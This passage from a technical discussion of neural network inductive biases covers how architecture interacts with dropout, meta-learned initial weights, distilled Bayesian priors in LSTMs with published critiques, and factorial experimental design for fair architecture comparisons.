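Architecture can also matter a great deal when its average effect is zero. If all the transformers had counted without dropout and none with it, and the other architecture had done the reverse, both would average 50%, and the interaction between architecture and dropout would explain all the variance.

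McCoy and colleagues found an interaction of this kind between the recurrent unit and the type of attention. On English questions, replacing location-based with content-based attention raised the simple recurrent network's median score from 43% to 64% but lowered the GRU's from 78% to 17%. Tree structure and parse information also interacted. Supplying the correct parse raised the tree-based GRU's score by 94 points but the ordinary GRU's by only 34, so the improvement can't be credited to the tree structure or the parse alone.

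### Architecture against initial weights

Experimenters can separate the effects of architecture and initial weights by optimizing the initial weights for each architecture. If the architectures then perform alike, the usual differences between them come largely from how well random initial weights suit each architecture.

Bencomo and colleagues did this with meta-learning, which uses many small tasks to find starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. For each task, the network takes one training step,

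θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L(θ)

where θ is the starting weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a few examples, and α contains a learned step size for each weight (⊙ means that each weight's gradient is multiplied by its own step size). The procedure then adjusts θ and α to reduce the loss of the updated network on other examples from the same task.

The researchers meta-trained 430 models, which were fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. They tried 16 combinations of depth and width for each architecture, chose the best on separate validation tasks, and repeated this with ten seeds. For comparison, they trained the chosen designs from random weights. There were three tasks:

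- **Concepts.** Learn a rule such as "red and striped" from five labelled objects. There are 16 possible objects, each with four yes/no features.
- **Remainders.** Learn the remainder after division by an unknown number from 20 noisy examples. The networks meta-trained on odd divisors up to 40 and then had to learn even ones.
- **Characters.** Tell 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters apart, given five examples of each.

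The table shows results for image inputs, with accuracy for concepts and characters and mean squared error for remainders. Networks with random weights trained for 200 steps on concepts and characters, but for only 10 steps on remainders because they soon began to overfit.

| Architecture | Concepts, random | Concepts, meta-learned | Remainders, random | Remainders, meta-learned | Characters, random | Characters, meta-learned |
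|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 63.5% | 82.3% | 35.1 | 0.98 | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional | 71.7% | 84.2% | 35.4 | 1.21 | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% | 12.6 | 0.87 | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 8.8 | 2.48 | 11.9% | 89.6% |

Meta-learning nearly eliminated the differences between architectures on remainders and changed their ranking. The transformer had the lowest error with random weights and the highest with meta-learned ones. On concepts, the gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from 8.2 to 3.5 points. Part of that narrowing only reflects higher overall accuracy, since the worst architecture made 1.29 times as many errors as the best before meta-learning and 1.25 times as many after.

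Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights. Their results for characters only partly support this. Meta-learning brought the transformer close to the convolutional network, but the LSTM still reached only 26%, and the gap between the best and worst architectures grew slightly, from 65 to 69 points.

Architecture mattered more when the meta-training tasks differed from the test tasks. After meta-training only on ancient alphabets, the convolutional network still classified 89.8% of the test characters correctly, while the transformer's accuracy fell to 55.4%.

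All four architectures failed when the new tasks were very different from those used in meta-training. In another version of the remainder task, the networks were meta-trained on divisors from 1 to 20 and then had to learn divisors from 21 to 40. Every error was above 50, and some were above 100. Always guessing the average remainder would give an error of about 80. When the examples covered all 100 possible inputs, coded as strings of bits, the meta-learned LSTM had an error of 113, while an LSTM trained from random weights for ten steps had an error of 22. The meta-learned LSTMs tended to produce curves like those for the small divisors, even when the examples contradicted them. Their initial weights carried a strong preference that was wrong for the new tasks, and a single training step was not enough to overcome it.

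### What do meta-learned weights contain?

Meta-learning might also let researchers choose the preference that goes into the initial weights. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They began with a Bayesian prior, a probability for each possible rule before any data. Each rule defines a formal language, which is a set of strings such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages that need fewer building blocks have a higher prior probability. They drew 25,000 languages from this prior and used them to meta-train an LSTM.

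When tested on 56 other languages, the LSTM learned from about as few examples as an existing Bayesian learner, while the same LSTM with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. Because the two LSTMs had the same architecture and training procedure, the difference came from the initial weights. Architecture still mattered, because the method worked less well with transformers.

The benefit was much smaller for English. After training on 8.6 million words of speech to children, the meta-trained LSTM had a perplexity of 19.66 and the standard one had 19.75. The gap was often larger with less training text. A published comment, *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, argues that these simulations don't show that the network can learn English rapidly.

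The similar scores on formal languages don't prove that the intended prior was transferred, especially as the Bayesian learner and the meta-training languages used different building blocks. McCoy and Griffiths therefore removed one building block at a time from the meta-training languages. Networks meta-trained without recursion, which repeats part of a string any number of times, did much worse on languages that need it.

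Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) argue in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* that meta-training gives the network useful mechanisms, such as a counter, rather than a preference for simple languages. They meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 languages, drawing simple languages more often for some networks and complex ones more often for others. Both groups did equally well afterwards. Meta-training on a single language could help as much as training on all 5,000, if that language required something like counting. GRUs, which can't count without limit because their state is bounded, gained nothing from the same meta-training.

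These results are hard to explain if the network has learned a preference for simplicity. The experiment that removed recursion fits both accounts, since a network is unlikely to develop a mechanism for recursion if its training never requires one. However, Goodale and colleagues did not look for counters inside their networks, so the mechanism is still an inference.

In a more recent criticism, *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) point out that the prior is not part of the objective when the network learns a new language. McCoy and Griffiths had trained for only 6 to 15 passes on sets of 10 or 100 strings. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55 passes, the training loss fell but the test loss gradually rose, most clearly for languages whose test strings rarely occurred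 in training. A Bayesian learner would normally resist this kind of overfitting.

They also question the score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings, many of them present in the training data. One test language consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 a's, the network had a perfect score. Yet it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 a's, more than twice the training maximum, so it had not learned to count without limit. The Bayesian learner had found the exact rule.

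Initial weights and the number of passes are both part of a learner, so meta-training did change the LSTM's inductive bias. The evidence applies only to short training and doesn't establish that the new bias matches the Bayesian prior.

### Designing a fairer comparison

The best way to detect interactions is a factorial design, in which the experimenter trains every architecture at every combination of the other settings. Kharitonov and Chaabouni changed one setting at a time, so we can't tell from their results whether the effect of dropout depends on the embedding size. Crossing their four networks with three dropout probabilities, three embedding sizes and three depths would give 108 combinations, or 2,160 runs with 20 seeds each, which is practical for small networks.

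Using the same settings for every architecture can favour one of them. On the nested strings, for example, 5% of transformers followed the hierarchical rule perfectly without dropout, 100% did with a dropout probability of 0.2, and 69% did with 0.5. The experimenter can instead tune each learner separately with the same search. McCoy and Griffiths did this for English, searching the same step sizes, dropout probabilities and numbers of passes for both kinds of LSTM. The experimenter should not use the disambiguating test set to tune these settings or to choose the stopping point.

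Comparing two architectures after tuning each one shows how they behave in practice, but tuning may give them different dropout rates, which could cause the difference in preference. A factorial design, which tests both architectures at the same set of dropout rates, shows whether the architecture matters at a given rate.

The architectures also need to be matched in size, but the number of weights and the amount of computation usually can't both be matched at once. Because of weight sharing, a convolutional network does more computation per weight than a fully connected network. If the difference in preference holds under each kind of matching, size is a less likely explanation. Making a small change to one component avoids much of this problem. For instance, McCoy and colleagues bounded the LSTM's cell state without adding any weights.

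The results should include every cell of the design, the variation between seeds, and the variance explained by each factor and interaction. A single average for each architecture would hide the kind of interaction found in the counting task.

### Which claims survive?

Some common claims about architectures hold only for particular learners. The restated versions below include the settings that matter most.

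| Claim about the architecture | Claim about the learner |
|---|---|
| LSTMs generalize linearly. | LSTMs trained to produce only the question, with a dropout of 0.1 and early stopping, usually move the first auxiliary. |
| LSTMs learn to count from one example. | They do so after an example of length 40 with a dropout of at least 0.2, but not reliably without dropout. |
| Convolutional networks compose and LSTMs do not. | This holds in the "thrice" task with an embedding size of 16, but not with 64. |
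| Meta-learning removes differences between architectures. | It can greatly reduce them on tasks like those in meta-training, but an LSTM may still do badly on images. |

A recurrent network that failed on the questions succeeded when Ahuja and colleagues trained it as a language model, so the first restatement specifies the training objective.

Other claims hold under more varied conditions. In the counting task, convolutional networks and transformers preferred memorization at every size and dropout probability where they reliably learned the training example. The tree-based GRU followed the hierarchical rule in both grammar tasks when given the correct parses, although McCoy and colleagues tested it only with a sequence-to-sequence objective.

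The proof that convolution reduces the amount of training data needed covers far more settings than any experiment. But it makes assumptions about the optimizer and the initial weights, so its conclusion, like an experiment's, applies to a class of learners and not to the architecture alone.
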